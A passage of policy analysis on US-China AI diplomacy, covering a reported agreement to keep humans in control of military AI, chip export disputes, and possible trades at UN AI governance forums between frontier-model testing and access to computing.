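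In September, Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails. After the trip, he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

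China came closest to linking the subjects when it protested against the new chip rule. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American export controls "economic coercion" and said they went against the two countries' common understandings. He promised China would do what was necessary to protect its interests, but he did not threaten to leave the AI talks. Bessent also kept the subjects apart, saying the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

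Officials may have linked chip access to AI controls in private. If they did not, the talks show that China will discuss AI safety and accept a general principle without getting better chips. They do not show that it would accept burdensome limits without them, because nobody has publicly asked it to. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage over it.

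The dialogue also gives China some of the standing it wants, since Trump describes the two countries as the only leading players in AI. But a two-country arrangement fits badly with China's claim to speak for a wider group. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), when a reporter asked in September whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel. Developing countries might reasonably wonder what would happen to their demands if Beijing and Washington reached a private agreement.

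The two governments scheduled the next AI round for 27 November, again under the trade mechanism, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Extending the truce would be an obvious occasion for China to ask for looser chip rules and for the United States to ask for firmer safety promises. But both sides also want the deal to cover soybeans, minerals and tariffs, any of which could take priority over AI safety.

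### Trading paragraphs at the UN

Diplomats at the UN could make a smaller exchange, in which each side accepts wording the other wants. The Global Digital Compact of 2024 looks like the result of one. Member states promised to create a scientific panel to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and asked the Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to fund AI capacity building. One ambassador from a developed country, Sweden, and one from a developing country, Zambia, led the negotiations.

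However, a final text that contains two demands does not show that one was traded for the other, because it does not record who gave up what. Good evidence of a trade would be a series of drafts in which the two passages changed together, or a delegate's account of accepting one in return for the other.

The same is true of resolution 79/325 on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which Costa Rica and Spain guided through negotiations. Developing countries may have bargained for their guaranteed co-chair on the Panel, but UN bodies routinely balance their posts in this way. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN set aside no new money for the Dialogue in its regular budget, so if developing countries did make a trade, they got representation rather than resources.

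The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024 are better evidence that the two sides can accommodate each other, since each government supported the other's text. China may have backed the American resolution hoping that Washington would back China's in return. Neither government gave up much, because neither resolution restricts frontier developers.

Camelli and de Mooij propose a larger package called the Global AI Governance Roadmap, which governments would develop over the first two Dialogues. One of its six annexes would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Another would improve access to AI through regional centres, shared computing power, multilingual data and a voluntary fund or credit scheme. Negotiating the two annexes together would let a government accept stricter tests in return for more computing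 power.

The package would need a rule that neither annex took effect without the other. Otherwise, governments could adopt the access annex and postpone the evaluation annex. If the fund were voluntary, developing countries might accept the tests and then find that nobody had paid into it. Frontier developers would bear most of the cost of testing, so the United States and China would have to agree even if every other country wanted the deal. Daws sees limited political support for an international agency that checks frontier models before release. He thinks a body that monitors risks after release may be more realistic.

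A smaller trade might be possible at the second Dialogue in May 2027. Governments that put development first could accept a sentence naming biological misuse and loss of control as shared concerns. In return, governments that put risk first could accept a sentence promising money for testers in developing countries. China could hardly object to the sentence on shared concerns, because Xi has already spoken about loss of control. The co-chairs could record both sentences as common understandings, but the Dialogue does not negotiate binding agreements, so it could not withdraw one if governments ignored the other.
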